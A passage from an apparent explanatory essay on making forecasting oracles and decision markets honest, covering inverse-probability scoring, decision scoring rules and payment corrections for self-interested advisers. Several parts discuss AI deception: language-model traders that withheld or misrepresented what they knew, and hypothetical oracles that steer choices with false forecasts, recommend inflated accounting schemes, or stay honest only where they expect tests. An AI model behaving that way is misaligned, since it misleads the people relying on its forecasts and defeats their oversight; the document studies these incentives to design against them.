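| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% |

Traders in the first two groups had no decision to influence, but they left the wrong urn ahead more than a sixth of the time. The opportunity to steer added only about three or four percentage points on average, including rounds in which steering was not profitable. For rounds in which it was profitable, the researchers' regression gives an error rate halfway through a session of about 19% when the asker drew from both urns and about 27% under the max rule.

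The third group is not a test of random choice as a remedy, because the theory also requires adjusting payments according to each action's probability, and the paper describes no such adjustment.

In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs against a clock, 92 of them under the coin toss and 94 under the max rule. Teschner and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. Their data are too imprecise to support that conclusion, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 5.7 points found in the first experiment. In the rounds where steering was profitable, the estimated effect of the max rule on pricing errors was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0.

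The researchers themselves felt tempted to trade honestly in practice runs, because investors are so used to pushing a price towards what they believe. An AI system trained to raise its score might not have that habit.

An asker also can't rely on other traders to correct false prices quickly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) experimented on 817 ordinary markets on the Manifold website. They raised some prices by five percentage points, lowered others by five, and left the rest alone. Traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. The effects faded more in markets with more traders or with an outside source of probabilities. Correcting a false price was profitable in these markets, unlike in Othman and Sandholm's example.

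Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. In a laboratory study by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers who suspected manipulation trusted the prices less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Recent trials, and AI traders

Two cryptocurrency organisations used decision markets to award grants in 2025. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest in which 430 people forecast how much each of 22 projects would increase deposits on a group of blockchains. The five projects with the highest forecasts each won a grant. Traders predicted that the winners would add about $239 million in total, which was roughly $200 million too high.

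Othman and Sandholm's theorem would lead us to expect traders to exaggerate the forecasts for projects they want chosen, and Optimism names strategic trading as a possible cause. But traders used play money, so they lost nothing by inflating a forecast, and some projects may have tried to influence their own results. The market's choices still outperformed a grants committee's by about $32.5 million, mostly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth.

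The Uniswap Foundation ran a trial with higher stakes (Geer, 2025). Over five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 on four projects, and a $100,000 grant went to the project with the largest predicted benefit. The winner's deposits were 11.8% above the forecast. This doesn't show whether traders had understated the benefit of a better project, because nobody will see what the other three would have done with the money. Geer called for stronger safeguards against insider bias.

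Neither trial tested AI traders. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, put language models into ordinary prediction markets, where each of three traders had part of the information needed to work out the answer. In 99% of the markets, the models on average revealed less in their public messages than in their private notes, and some deceived the others about what they knew. But they planned badly, becoming more truthful in rounds 3 and 6 as if the market were about to end, even when it had nine rounds. Telling them to maximize their long-run profit made no difference. Most of these traders were small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so stronger systems may not plan as badly.

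Noticing a stronger trader's lies also requires capable rivals. Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models combined their information more often than the small ones in the three easier kinds of market, but did no better in the hardest kind, where each trader had to reason several steps about what the others knew.

An AI trader can also learn to manipulate without planning to. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market whose traders were simple learning programs. Each program saw some evidence about two urns, adjusted the forecasts it received, and gradually changed its behavior to raise its score. Under a deterministic decision rule, the programs learned to manipulate in the way the theory predicts, although the resulting decisions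 were often surprisingly good. When the asker chose partly at random and adjusted the scores to match, the programs quickly learned to report accurately.

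## Choosing the action partly at random

The impossibility results for honest scoring all depend on actions that the asker is certain not to take. If the asker sometimes takes an action that looks worse, it may test any of the forecasts, so lying about such an action can lower the oracle's score.

Some randomness isn't enough to keep the oracle honest, because its expected loss from being tested on a false forecast may be smaller than its gain from steering the choice. In the earlier example, A has a 50% chance of success and B has 25%. The asker now takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and scores the oracle with the ordinary logarithmic rule. An honest oracle's expected score is 0.9 × (−0.693) + 0.1 × (−0.562), or −0.680. If the oracle instead reports A at just under 25%, the asker chooses B 90% of the time. The false forecast has an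 expected score of −0.837 when the asker takes A, but the oracle's overall expected score is still higher, at −0.590. This lie improves the oracle's expected score until the asker takes the action with the lower forecast about 32% of the time.

A more careful lie still benefits the oracle when the asker randomizes more. The oracle can report about 34% for both actions, with B very slightly ahead, so that neither forecast is badly wrong. It gains from this lie until the asker takes the less favored action about 38% of the time. An asker who randomized that much would hardly be using the forecasts.

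### Dividing the score by the probability

Chen and colleagues solved this by changing the payment as well as the choice. The asker uses a decision rule with full support, so every action on the menu has a positive probability whatever the oracle reports. Once the outcome is known, the asker works out the ordinary score and divides it by the probability with which it chose the action. The result is the *inverse-probability score*:

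$$\frac{S(P(a),\omega)}{R(P,a)}.$$

The division barely changes the score of an action that had a 90% chance, but it multiplies the score of an action that had a 10% chance by ten. The oracle's expected score is then

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{\omega} R(P,a)\,Q(a,\omega)\,\frac{S(P(a),\omega)}{R(P,a)}=\sum_{a}\sum_{\omega} Q(a,\omega)\,S(P(a),\omega).$$

The report could influence which forecast the asker scored only through the probabilities $R(P,a)$, and these cancel. The oracle's expected score is now the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions, as if the asker had tried every one. Each row of the table is therefore a separate forecasting problem, and a strictly proper rule rewards honesty in each.

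In the example, with the asker again choosing 90% to 10%, the sums are as follows.

| Report | Action | Chance that the asker takes it | Expected score if taken, after division | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 90% | −0.770 | −0.693 |
| Honest | B | 10% | −5.623 | −0.562 |
| A just under 25% | A | 10% | −8.370 | −0.837 |
| A just under 25% | B | 90% | −0.625 | −0.562 |

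The total is −1.255 for honesty and −1.399 for the lie. The lie leaves B's contribution unchanged and makes A's worse. The totals would be the same if the asker split the probability between the actions 60/40 or 99/1, so honesty scores higher whenever both actions have a positive probability.

Chen and colleagues compare the asker to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on them and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting the graded question in inverse proportion to that chance. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

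Because the probabilities cancel, the oracle doesn't need to know them, and the asker doesn't need to fix a decision rule in advance. The asker can read the forecasts before deciding how likely to make each action, as long as no action gets zero probability and the asker divides the score by the probabilities it actually uses. Adding a constant to the score no longer matters, since it adds the same expected amount whatever the oracle reports. The asker can also refuse to act most of the time, and leave the oracle unscored at those times, as long as every action on the menu keeps some chance of being chosen.

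The same division works in a decision market, where the asker applies it to the difference between a trader's score and the previous one. In the hiring example, a trader could profit from correcting Developer A's price only by also pushing down the price of Developer B, the better candidate. With the division, she expects to make half a cent by correcting A's price alone. If she also pushes B from 80% to just under 70%, she expects to lose about half a cent on that trade.

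In their 2011 paper on decision markets, Chen and colleagues showed that the equivalence is general. Each trader expects the same payments as in a set of separate prediction markets, one per action, that all settle. The weaknesses of ordinary prediction markets therefore remain. A trader who trades more than once can post a false price, wait for it to mislead others, and profit from correcting their errors. If evidence about one action also bears on another, it is an open question when prices reflect everything the traders know.

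### Why every action needs a chance

The division only works if no probability is zero. Chen and colleagues proved that no other formula can do without this condition in a market. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the final prices lead the asker to give some action, say C, no chance at all.
2. Consider two beliefs that a trader might hold, $Q$ and $Q'$, which agree about every action except C.
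3. The trader's expected payment depends only on the actions that the asker might take, and C isn't one of them. So any given forecast has the same expected payment under $Q$ as under $Q'$.
4. The forecast that pays best under $Q$ must then also pay best under $Q'$. But strict properness requires that reporting $Q$ is the only best forecast for a trader who believes $Q$, and that reporting $Q'$ is the only best forecast for one who believes $Q'$.

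The requirements in step 4 can't both hold, since $Q$ and $Q'$ are different forecasts.

The proof holds the asker's probabilities fixed while the trader's forecast varies. This is possible in a market because the probabilities depend on the final prices, which other traders may set. A single oracle's report determines the probabilities directly, so the proof doesn't cover that case. Chen and colleagues later showed that a few decision rules without full support work for a single oracle. For example, with two outcomes and a suitable version of the quadratic score, the asker can exclude an action whose forecast is exactly 50%, as long as the action has some chance of being chosen at 49.9% and at 50.1%. An oracle that believes 60% would still lose by reporting 50%, even though nobody would test the forecast.

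All such exceptions are isolated in this way. Any report that leads the asker to exclude an action must have another report arbitrarily close to it that leads the asker to exclude none. An asker who rules out every action with a bad forecast does so across a whole range of reports, so the exceptions don't help.

Dividing by the action's probability is also hard to avoid. More elaborate formulas can score the whole table at once, but in every strictly proper formula for a market, the part of the payment that depends on the outcome varies inversely with that probability. Frongillo and Kash (2012) showed in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that results of this kind follow from the same theorem about convex functions that covers ordinary scoring rules and many auctions.

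### What random choice costs

Choosing partly at random means the asker sometimes takes a worse action. In the example, giving B a 10% chance lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. The asker can make this loss as small as it likes by lowering the probability of choosing B, because the theorem requires only that the probability is positive. But as the probability falls, the multiplier rises. If the asker takes an action 1% of the time, it must multiply that action's score by 100.

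This doesn't change the oracle's average score, but it makes individual scores vary widely. If the asker chooses A 99% of the time, an honest oracle usually scores about −0.70, or somewhat more or less if its forecast for A isn't exactly 50%. One time in a hundred, the asker chooses B, and the oracle scores about −29 if B fails and −139 if it succeeds. Honesty beats the lie by an average of only 0.144 per decision, and chance typically moves the honest oracle's average score by that much even after about 2,600 decisions. If the asker chooses A 90% of the time, chance variation shrinks to that size after about 210 decisions. An AI system that learns from its scores therefore needs far more data when the asker rarely takes the actions that look worse.

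The asker also risks very large payments. Chen and colleagues proved that if a strictly proper decision market lets some action's probability come arbitrarily close to zero, the asker's possible payments have no upper limit. An asker with a fixed budget can calculate the lowest probability it can afford to give each action. It takes the most it could owe for that action before dividing by the action's probability, and divides that amount by the budget.

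For example, suppose an asker pays $1,000 for each point of quadratic score, and both prices start at 50% and finish at 80% for A and 30% for B. Before dividing by the probability of the chosen action, the asker could owe at most $420 if it takes A and $320 if it takes B. With a budget of $20,000, it must give B at least a 1.6% chance, and can take A the other 98.4% of the time. With a budget of $2,000, it must give B at least a 16% chance. With $700, the lowest affordable probabilities for A and B add up to more than 100%, so no decision rule fits the budget.

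Human experts may dislike the arrangement too. The guarantee of honesty assumes they care only about their average payment, but someone who might lose a hundred times the usual amount may well refuse to take part. Chen and colleagues noted that a version with tradable shares would need either variable payouts or large payments up front, and called both undesirable. Wang and Pfeiffer later worked out a share-trading version.

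### Uses in machine learning and in science

Choosing at random has the smallest downside when the asker has to experiment anyway. In a *bandit problem*, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, such as which advertisement to show, and sees only the result of the chosen option. They must sometimes try an option that looks worse, in case it turns out to be better.

Wang and Pfeiffer designed their simulated decision market for this setting. They had in mind companies that hold private data about the same customers and could advise a shared system without revealing the data. The asker chose the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided each logarithmic score by the probability of the choice it had made. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 learning programs, each shown only one ball, learned to forecast about as accurately as a single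 program shown all the balls. The asker's results fell short of the ideal because it chose the urn that looked worse a tenth of the time. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that standard bandit methods could reduce this loss.

The simulations are weaker evidence that the asker needed to randomize. When a single program advised an asker who followed the max rule, it learned to report honestly in most runs, even though it could have scored higher by steering the choice. In other runs, it learned to understate one urn, but only after drawing a red ball from the other, a sign that the other urn was good. After a blue ball, it would have had to understate the rival urn by much more to change the choice, and any smaller understatement would have lowered its score. The programs learned by small adjustments, so they didn't find the larger understatement.

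With three programs and the max rule, the first program learned to overstate its forecasts for both urns, and the later ones corrected them. The final forecasts were as accurate as under random choice, though the first program received most of the reward. Choosing at random did little to improve accuracy in these runs. A more capable learner might find ways to misreport that these programs missed, and Wang and Pfeiffer propose repeating the test with methods that search more widely. They also suggest avoiding randomization by rewarding forecasters based on how their reports compare with one another's, but they haven't tested this.

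Researchers have also used random selection to choose real experiments. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) used a market to decide which of 41 social science experiments to repeat. All 41 had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and were published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. The researchers gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether the results would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

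The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. Each of those 17 therefore had a 2 in 17 chance of being selected, or about 12%. The researchers multiplied payoffs by the inverse of each study's probability of selection, which was 8.5 for the middle group. Without the random draw, the traders would have had a reason to trade only on the studies most likely to be selected.

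Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. The prices had implied replication rates of about 87% and 30%, respectively. Neither of the two randomly drawn studies replicated. Across all 26 repeated studies, the correlation between prices and results was 0.51. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. The researchers called this suggestive evidence because their threshold for statistical significance was 0.5%. A simple survey of the forecasters predicted the results almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48.

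Holzmeister and colleagues did not run a second market without the random draw, so we can't tell from their results whether the draw made the traders more honest. The results do show that an asker can carry out such a rule when little is at stake. At worst, the draw would have led them to spend money repeating a less interesting study.

### Draws that nobody would carry out

In many decisions, a bad random choice would do serious harm. If an oracle forecasts that a treatment will almost certainly kill the patient, no hospital will give it just because a random draw selected it. Chen and colleagues raised this objection to their own scheme. The project manager in their example would sometimes have to hire the slower developer, which they said was "simply not credible behavior". They thought decision markets would probably need a more credible design before they could be used in practice.

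If the asker is unwilling to take a disastrous action, the scheme is undermined even if the draw never selects one, because the oracle's incentives depend on what it expects the asker to do. If it expects the asker to ignore a draw that selects a certain action, that action's real probability is zero, whatever the asker has announced, and the oracle can lie about it without being tested. The action doesn't have to be disastrous, because the asker will refuse to test any action that the oracle has made to look disastrous.

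An asker might claim to give every action a chance but never take one with a forecast below 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, the oracle can then report a 1% chance for A and tell the truth about B. The asker always takes B, and the oracle's expected score is −0.562. Honest forecasts would give it a lower expected score, −1.255, because both forecasts would count and every logarithmic score is negative or zero.

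Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, an honest forecast has a positive expected score, so the oracle gains by getting more actions tested. Suppose there is also an action C that is certain to fail. If the oracle honestly forecasts a 0% chance of success, the asker will never take C. If it reports 5% instead, the asker will occasionally take C, and the oracle's expected score rises by 0.995. The quadratic rule therefore rewards the oracle for making disastrous actions look tolerable, whereas the logarithmic rule rewards it for making good actions look too dangerous to try. By the full-support theorem, no other formula would make the oracle honest about every action either.

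One reply is to use random choice only when the stakes are small, as in the replication market. This avoids the problem but gives up the decisions where good advice is most valuable. Making the probability tiny doesn't solve the problem for larger stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars costs a company only $1,000 on average, which it might accept in advance. But if the draw selects that action, the company must knowingly lose the billion. An automatic system that carried out the draw with no human veto would make the promise believable, but the company would still lose the money if the draw selected that action.

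The asker could also restrict the menu to actions it can tolerate, since only actions on the menu need a positive probability. This works if the asker can judge from its own knowledge which actions are tolerable and keeps to that judgement whatever the oracle reports. A company might consider both solar and wind acceptable until the oracle forecasts that the solar plant will bankrupt it. If the company then drops solar, it is again excluding an action because of the oracle's forecast. It could prevent this by asking only about profit and loss, but then the oracle couldn't warn it of a real bankruptcy. Randomizing only among actions that still look acceptable after the forecasts requires a different kind of scoring, with at least two predictors.

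For an AI system, random choice may matter only during training. Developers could train an oracle on many harmless decisions, take some of the actions with bad forecasts, and divide each score by the probability of taking that action. They could then use the trained oracle for serious decisions without choosing at random. A promise to test rejected actions would not be enough, because training can only respond to tests that happen. If developers take rejected actions one time in a thousand, 100,000 training decisions will include about 100 tests of them. At one time in a billion, there will almost certainly be no tests, and training will reward the same false forecasts as the max rule.

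Even with enough tests, the oracle's honesty might not carry over from harmless decisions to serious ones. It will carry over if training has produced an oracle that simply reports its beliefs. But if the oracle has learned to maximize its score, and can tell which decisions the asker would never leave to chance, it could steer those decisions while being honest about the harmless ones.

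## Paying the oracle for results instead of accuracy

An asker that can't accept choosing actions at random can keep the max rule and change how it pays the oracle. Othman and Sandholm, who described the steering problem, also found a score that solves it for a single oracle and two outcomes. If the oracle gives the chosen action a probability $p$ of success, the asker pays $1-(1-p)^2$ after a success and $-p^2$ after a failure. This is the ordinary squared-error score with one extra point for success.

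If the action's true chance of success is $q$, the oracle's expected score is

$$2pq-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2 .$$

The oracle does best by reporting $p=q$, which gives it an expected score of $q^2$. Whichever action the asker takes, the oracle's expected score is at most the square of that action's true chance of success. If the oracle reports honestly, the asker takes the action most likely to succeed, so the oracle gets the largest of these squares in expectation.

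In the example where A has a 50% chance of success and B has 25%, an honest oracle's expected score is 0.25. Understating A's chance of success so that the asker takes B lowers the expected score to 0.0625, and exaggerating B's chance to 51% instead lowers it to slightly below zero. An action that is certain to fail can never earn the oracle more than zero, whereas under the ordinary logarithmic and quadratic scores, such an action was the most profitable one to steer towards.

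The bonus for success must be at least one point for an honest oracle's expected score to keep rising as the action's chance of success, $q$, goes from 0% to 100%. With a bonus of half a point, the expected score would be $q^2-q/2$. That is zero both for an action with an even chance and for one that is certain to fail, but −0.04 for an action with a 40% chance. An oracle whose best action had a 40% chance would therefore gain by steering the asker to an action that is certain to fail.

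Like any score under the max rule, this one can't reward the oracle for accuracy about the actions that the asker rejects.

### Selling the oracle shares in the outcome

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends this idea to any number of outcomes. In their setting, an expert recommends one action and predicts what will happen if the asker takes it. The asker follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to a formula called a *decision scoring rule*. The asker assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and wants the action with the highest expected utility.

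Under the simplest such rule, which is linear, the asker pays the expert a fixed fraction of the utility it obtains, as a company might give a consultant 1% of its profits. The consultant then earns most by recommending the action with the highest expected profit. But the forecast doesn't affect the payment, so the consultant has no reason to make it accurate.

The asker can also get an accurate figure by selling the shares instead of giving them away. Suppose each share pays one dollar per point of utility, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by one dollar for each share bought. The expert keeps buying until the next fraction of a share would cost more than it expects to get back, so the price at which it stops reveals the expected utility. In practice, the expert can report the expected utility instead of trading, and the asker can work out how many shares an expert with that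 belief would buy and what they would cost.

For example, suppose the oracle believes that solar has an expected utility of 6 points and wind has 4.

| Recommendation | Reported expected utility | Cost of the shares | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6 | $18 | $36 | $18 |
| Solar | 8 | $32 | $48 | $16 |
| Solar | 4 | $8 | $24 | $16 |
| Wind | 4 | $8 | $16 | $8 |
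| Wind | 6 | $18 | $24 | $6 |

The oracle does best by recommending solar and reporting 6. If it overstates the figure, it buys some shares for more than they are worth, and if it understates the figure, it misses some that cost less than they are worth. Othman and Sandholm's score works the same way. A share pays one dollar after a success, the price rises by 50 cents with each share bought, and an oracle that reports $p$ buys $2p$ shares for a total of $p^2$ dollars.

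Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, every rule in their setting that never rewards a dishonest report amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in this way. The asker can choose the prices, but they must not fall as the expert buys more, and they must be the same for every action. The expert must also never hold a negative number of shares (a short position), because it would then make money when the project does badly and would gain by recommending a bad action.

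The ban on short selling also applies when the asker consults several experts and any of them might still change the decision, so the scheme can't work like an ordinary market, where traders profit by pushing down prices that are too high. It also can't pay experts according to how much they change the asker's mind. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to the same expected utility, the expert's expected payment must be the same for both, even if only one of them changes the decision. Chen and colleagues' decision markets can reward experts for improving a forecast, but only because the asker sometimes takes a worse action at random.

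In theory, even a tiny share of the payoff gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. An expert that has to spend money or effort to become well informed needs a larger share. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the payments that limit the asker's worst-case regret when the asker never learns how much money or effort the expert spent on getting informed.

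### Why the details of the forecast go unrewarded

An asker might want to know more than the expected utility, such as the chance of a ruinous loss. The asker could have the oracle recommend an action and score its full forecast for that action by the quadratic rule, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this can reward the oracle for recommending a bad action. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to a bad one. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad action, so the oracle recommends the bad action.

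They proved that no other formula does better. An asker that always gets the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility. To see why, suppose one project, Steady, is certain to make a $5 million profit, and another, Gamble, has an even chance of making $10 million or nothing. The asker cares only about expected profit, so it considers them equally good.

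1. Suppose that the formula pays an honest oracle slightly more, on average, for Steady than for Gamble.
2. Now raise Gamble's chance of making $10 million by a tiny amount. The asker strictly prefers Gamble, but the payment for Gamble has hardly changed, so the oracle still earns more by recommending Steady. The formula has rewarded a bad recommendation.
3. The same happens if the formula pays slightly more for Gamble and we improve Steady. An honest oracle must therefore get the same expected payment for any two actions with the same expected utility.
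4. Now fix one reported forecast and vary the true probabilities, keeping the expected utility the same. The expected payment for that report changes in a straight line as the true probabilities change. It can never exceed the honest payment, which step 3 showed to be constant, and it equals the honest payment when the report is true. A straight line that touches a ceiling partway along, and never goes above it, must run along the ceiling.

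So a false forecast with the right expected utility earns the oracle the same reward as the truth. The asker may be able to penalize such a forecast only if it gives zero probability to an outcome that could happen. With only two outcomes, a false forecast can't have the right expected utility, because the expected utility determines the probability of success.

Chen and colleagues had approached the problem from the other side, by asking what an asker's preferences must be like for any payment to elicit its favorite action. They imagined an asker who ranks whole probability distributions over outcomes, and who need not be maximizing expected utility. A suitable payment exists exactly when a convex function can represent the ranking. Such a function gives each distribution a number, with higher numbers for preferred distributions, and the number for a mixture of two distributions is never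 above the average of their numbers, weighted in the same proportions. (The theorem also has a technical condition about the function's slopes.)

Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets the condition, including people who are cautious with money, since their utilities already reflect that caution. An asker who sometimes prefers tossing a coin between two actions to taking either one doesn't meet it. For example, a hospital with one kidney and two equally deserving patients might consider a coin toss fairer than choosing between them. The oracle's expected payment for the toss is never higher than for the better-paying action, so no payment could make it recommend the toss over both actions.

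If the function is strictly convex, the same construction also rewards an honest forecast of the recommended action's outcomes. With two outcomes, $p^2$ is such a function for an asker that wants success, and the construction produces Othman and Sandholm's score. With more outcomes, no strictly convex function works for an asker that maximizes expected utility, because the function would have to give the same number to Steady, Gamble and every mixture of them, and a strictly convex function can't stay constant along a line.

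An asker that also places a little value on predictability can reward the oracle for forecasting honestly. Suppose it measures utility on a scale from 0 to 100, pays one dollar per point, and adds one dollar per point of quadratic score for the full forecast. The oracle then strictly gains from forecasting all ten outcomes honestly. It may recommend a slightly worse action that is easier to predict, but this would sacrifice at most 0.9 points of utility, because the expected quadratic score of an honest forecast lies between 0.1 and 1. The theorem rules out a perfect payment scheme, but this one comes close. However, an oracle learning from its payments would get only a faint signal about the accuracy of its forecast's details, because chance would move the utility by much more.

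### What the asker must be able to judge

Chen and colleagues write that an expert who receives a percentage of the profit is "no longer interested in making an accurate prediction". Selling the expert shares of the profit at rising prices gives it a reason to be accurate again about one number. Under both arrangements, the oracle earns more when the outcome is, or appears to be, what the asker wants.

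The asker must therefore be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Under the linear rule, it can wait to see what happens and grade only that outcome, so it doesn't have to write down a utility for every possible outcome in advance. People may well find this easier than choosing an action by reading full forecasts, which requires comparing long lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

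But by the time the asker grades the outcome, the action may have changed the asker or its instruments. Suppose the company measures utility by the profit in its accounts. Besides solar, it could choose an accounting scheme that would really be worth 4 points but would show up in the accounts as 9. With shares sold at the prices above, the oracle expects to make $40.50 by recommending the scheme and $18 by recommending solar. Its forecast of 9 would also be accurate, since the accounts would show 9. The same problem arises if the asker grades outcomes by personal judgement, because an action that leaves the asker misinformed about the results can earn the same grade as one that succeeds.

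Payment for accuracy doesn't entirely avoid this problem. An action that jams a measuring instrument makes its reading easy to predict, so an oracle with a symmetric score could gain by steering the asker towards that action. The oracle would score just as well if the instrument jammed at "failure" as at "success". Payment for results rewards only tampering that produces a reading of "success", which an asker is less likely to investigate.

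Reading the forecast before acting gives an asker only limited protection against the accounting scheme, because of the theorem on expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer also showed that, except in degenerate cases, the payment can depend only on an outcome's utility, so two outcomes with the same utility must earn the oracle the same amount. If the payment formula counts 9 points from honest sales and 9 points from false accounts as equal, the oracle loses nothing by predicting honest sales when the points would come from false accounts. If the company would reject the scheme after reading an accurate description, the oracle gains by describing it falsely.

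It is doubtful whether such a system is still only a predictor. It still only reports probabilities, and the asker can still refuse to act. But it now gains by choosing its answers for their effects, which people hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions. In the bank run example, suppose the newspaper rewards its oracle by Othman and Sandholm's score and counts the bank's survival as a success. Honestly reporting a 10% chance of a run gives the oracle an expected score of 0.81. It can get about 0.84 by reporting 2%, which calms depositors and lowers the true chance to about 8%. This is much better for the bank than the 97% forecast that the logarithmic score favored, but it is still false, and the oracle chose it for its effect on readers.

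Rewarding an oracle for results also requires developers to decide which outcomes are good, a decision that symmetric scores leave to the reader. If developers could specify what people want well enough to reward it safely, they could train an AI system to pursue it directly and would have less need for an oracle. The counterargument is that grading one outcome after the fact is easier than specifying a goal in advance, and that a person still decides whether to act. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding results removes the need to score two predictors against each other.

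### Advisers with a stake in the decision

An adviser with an outside stake in the decision, such as the consultant with wind-turbine shares, needs a different correction. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2012) proposed that the asker pay the expert an ordinary strictly proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the expert is left with the ordinary score and does best by being honest.

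In Boutilier's example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the rental is worth $4 to the forecaster. She pays him $100 minus $100 times the squared error of his forecast. If he believes the chance of rain is 30%, reporting 40% loses him $1 of this payment on average, but he gains $4 because the mayor rents the hall. He gains overall from reporting 40% whenever he believes the chance is between 20% and 40%. If the mayor deducts $4 from his payment each time she rents the hall, he no longer gains by misreporting.

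The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 40% threshold. She can announce the score and promise to deduct from it whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. But she has to know what each decision is worth to him, and in the general case what it is worth under each outcome. If she thinks the hall is worth only $3 to him and deducts that, he still gains by lying when his true estimate is between 30% and 40%.

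Boutilier proved that such errors have limited effects. If the asker knows each of the expert's stakes to within a range of $\delta$, the expert can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying. The limit falls to $\delta$ if the asker estimates every stake at the same point in its range, such as the middle. The harmful lies also occur close to the threshold, where the asker is nearly indifferent between the two decisions. Raising the payments also helps. If the mayor multiplied her payments by four and still deducted $3, the forecaster would gain by lying only when the forecaster's actual estimate was between 35% and 40%.

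Honest advice can still be too expensive, because an expert who expects to get his favorite decision by staying silent will refuse to take part unless the payment makes up for losing it. In the worst case, the asker has to pay the full difference between what the expert's best and worst results are worth to him. This makes sense only if the expert has much less at stake than the asker.

An asker often doesn't know what its advisers stand to gain or lose. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes a city that asks several experts for the probability of an extreme weather event and spends more on flood barriers the higher their average answer. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own land that the barriers would make less valuable. The city doesn't know which experts have which interest.

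With a decision that varies continuously like this, some lie is always profitable. Suppose one expert advises the city, and would gain $2,000 if his forecast rose from 0% to 100%, and proportionally less for smaller increases. The city pays him $10,000 minus $10,000 times the squared error. Overstating the probability by a fraction $x$ earns him $2{,}000x$ dollars from the decision and lowers his expected payment from the city by $10{,}000x^2$ dollars. The loss shrinks faster than the gain as $x$ gets smaller, so a small enough lie leaves him better off. His most profitable lie is ten percentage points. Doubling the city's payment reduces that to five points, but no finite payment reduces it to zero.

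Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no payment scheme escapes this. If the decision responds to the experts' beliefs at all, then for some beliefs it will differ from the decision that honest reports would have produced. For the flood barriers, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the unavoidable error is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ is a limit on the experts' combined outside interests, $\beta$ is the city's budget for payments, $\ell$ is the amount by which spending rises as the average forecast goes from 0% to 100%, and $n$ is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the error. Making the spending twice as responsive to the forecasts multiplies it by four. Consulting more experts reduces it because each one has less influence, though with a fixed budget each one also has less reason to work hard on the forecast.

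They also designed a scheme that comes close to this limit for a family of decision functions. It concentrates payments where a small change in a report would change the decision most. In a simulation of lending based on data from a study in Uganda, it raised the lender's profits.

Bribes are easier to prevent than interests the experts already have. If a construction company has to pay the experts to lie, the city can reward honesty so well that a bribe would cost the company more than it would earn from the extra barriers. If the city's budget is large enough for this, a company that calculates correctly offers no bribes, and the city gets the decision it intended.

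The city can use the scheme without knowing any expert's stake. But to know how wrong its decision might be, it needs an upper limit on the experts' combined stakes, and to rule out bribes, it needs to know how much a briber could gain. In Boutilier's model and in that of Wüthrich and colleagues, the decision has no effect on the event the experts predict. It rains or stays dry wherever the mayor holds her ceremony, so she can check every forecast. A consultant who advises the company on solar and wind has a stake in the decision and also makes forecasts that nobody will test. The company could deal with both problems by using a decision scoring rule and subtracting the consultant's stake from the payment, but only if it knew the stake.

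An adviser may also be able to influence the event being predicted. For example, an employee might predict that a software release will be late and then delay it to make the prediction come true. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, Shi and co-authors showed in 2009 that preventing such sabotage by $n$ experts can cost up to $n$ times as much as paying experts without that influence.

These methods suit human advisers, because people can often estimate an adviser's stake in a decision in money. But an AI oracle might acquire a goal in training that its developers don't know about. They then couldn't estimate and subtract what a decision is worth to the oracle, and they would have no upper bound on how much score it would give up to pursue that goal.

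## Scoring two predictors against each other

Paying for results keeps an oracle honest by giving it a stake in what happens. Hudson's proposal takes the opposite approach and tries to make the predictor indifferent to which action the asker takes. The asker puts the same questions to two predictors and pays each one its own ordinary score minus the other's. If they report the tables $P_1$ and $P_2$, the asker takes action $a$, and outcome $\omega$ occurs, the first predictor gets

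$$S(P_1(a),\omega)-S(P_2(a),\omega)$$

and the second gets the negative of that. With more than two predictors, each gets its own score minus the average score of the others. This is called a *zero-sum score* because the payments always add up to zero.
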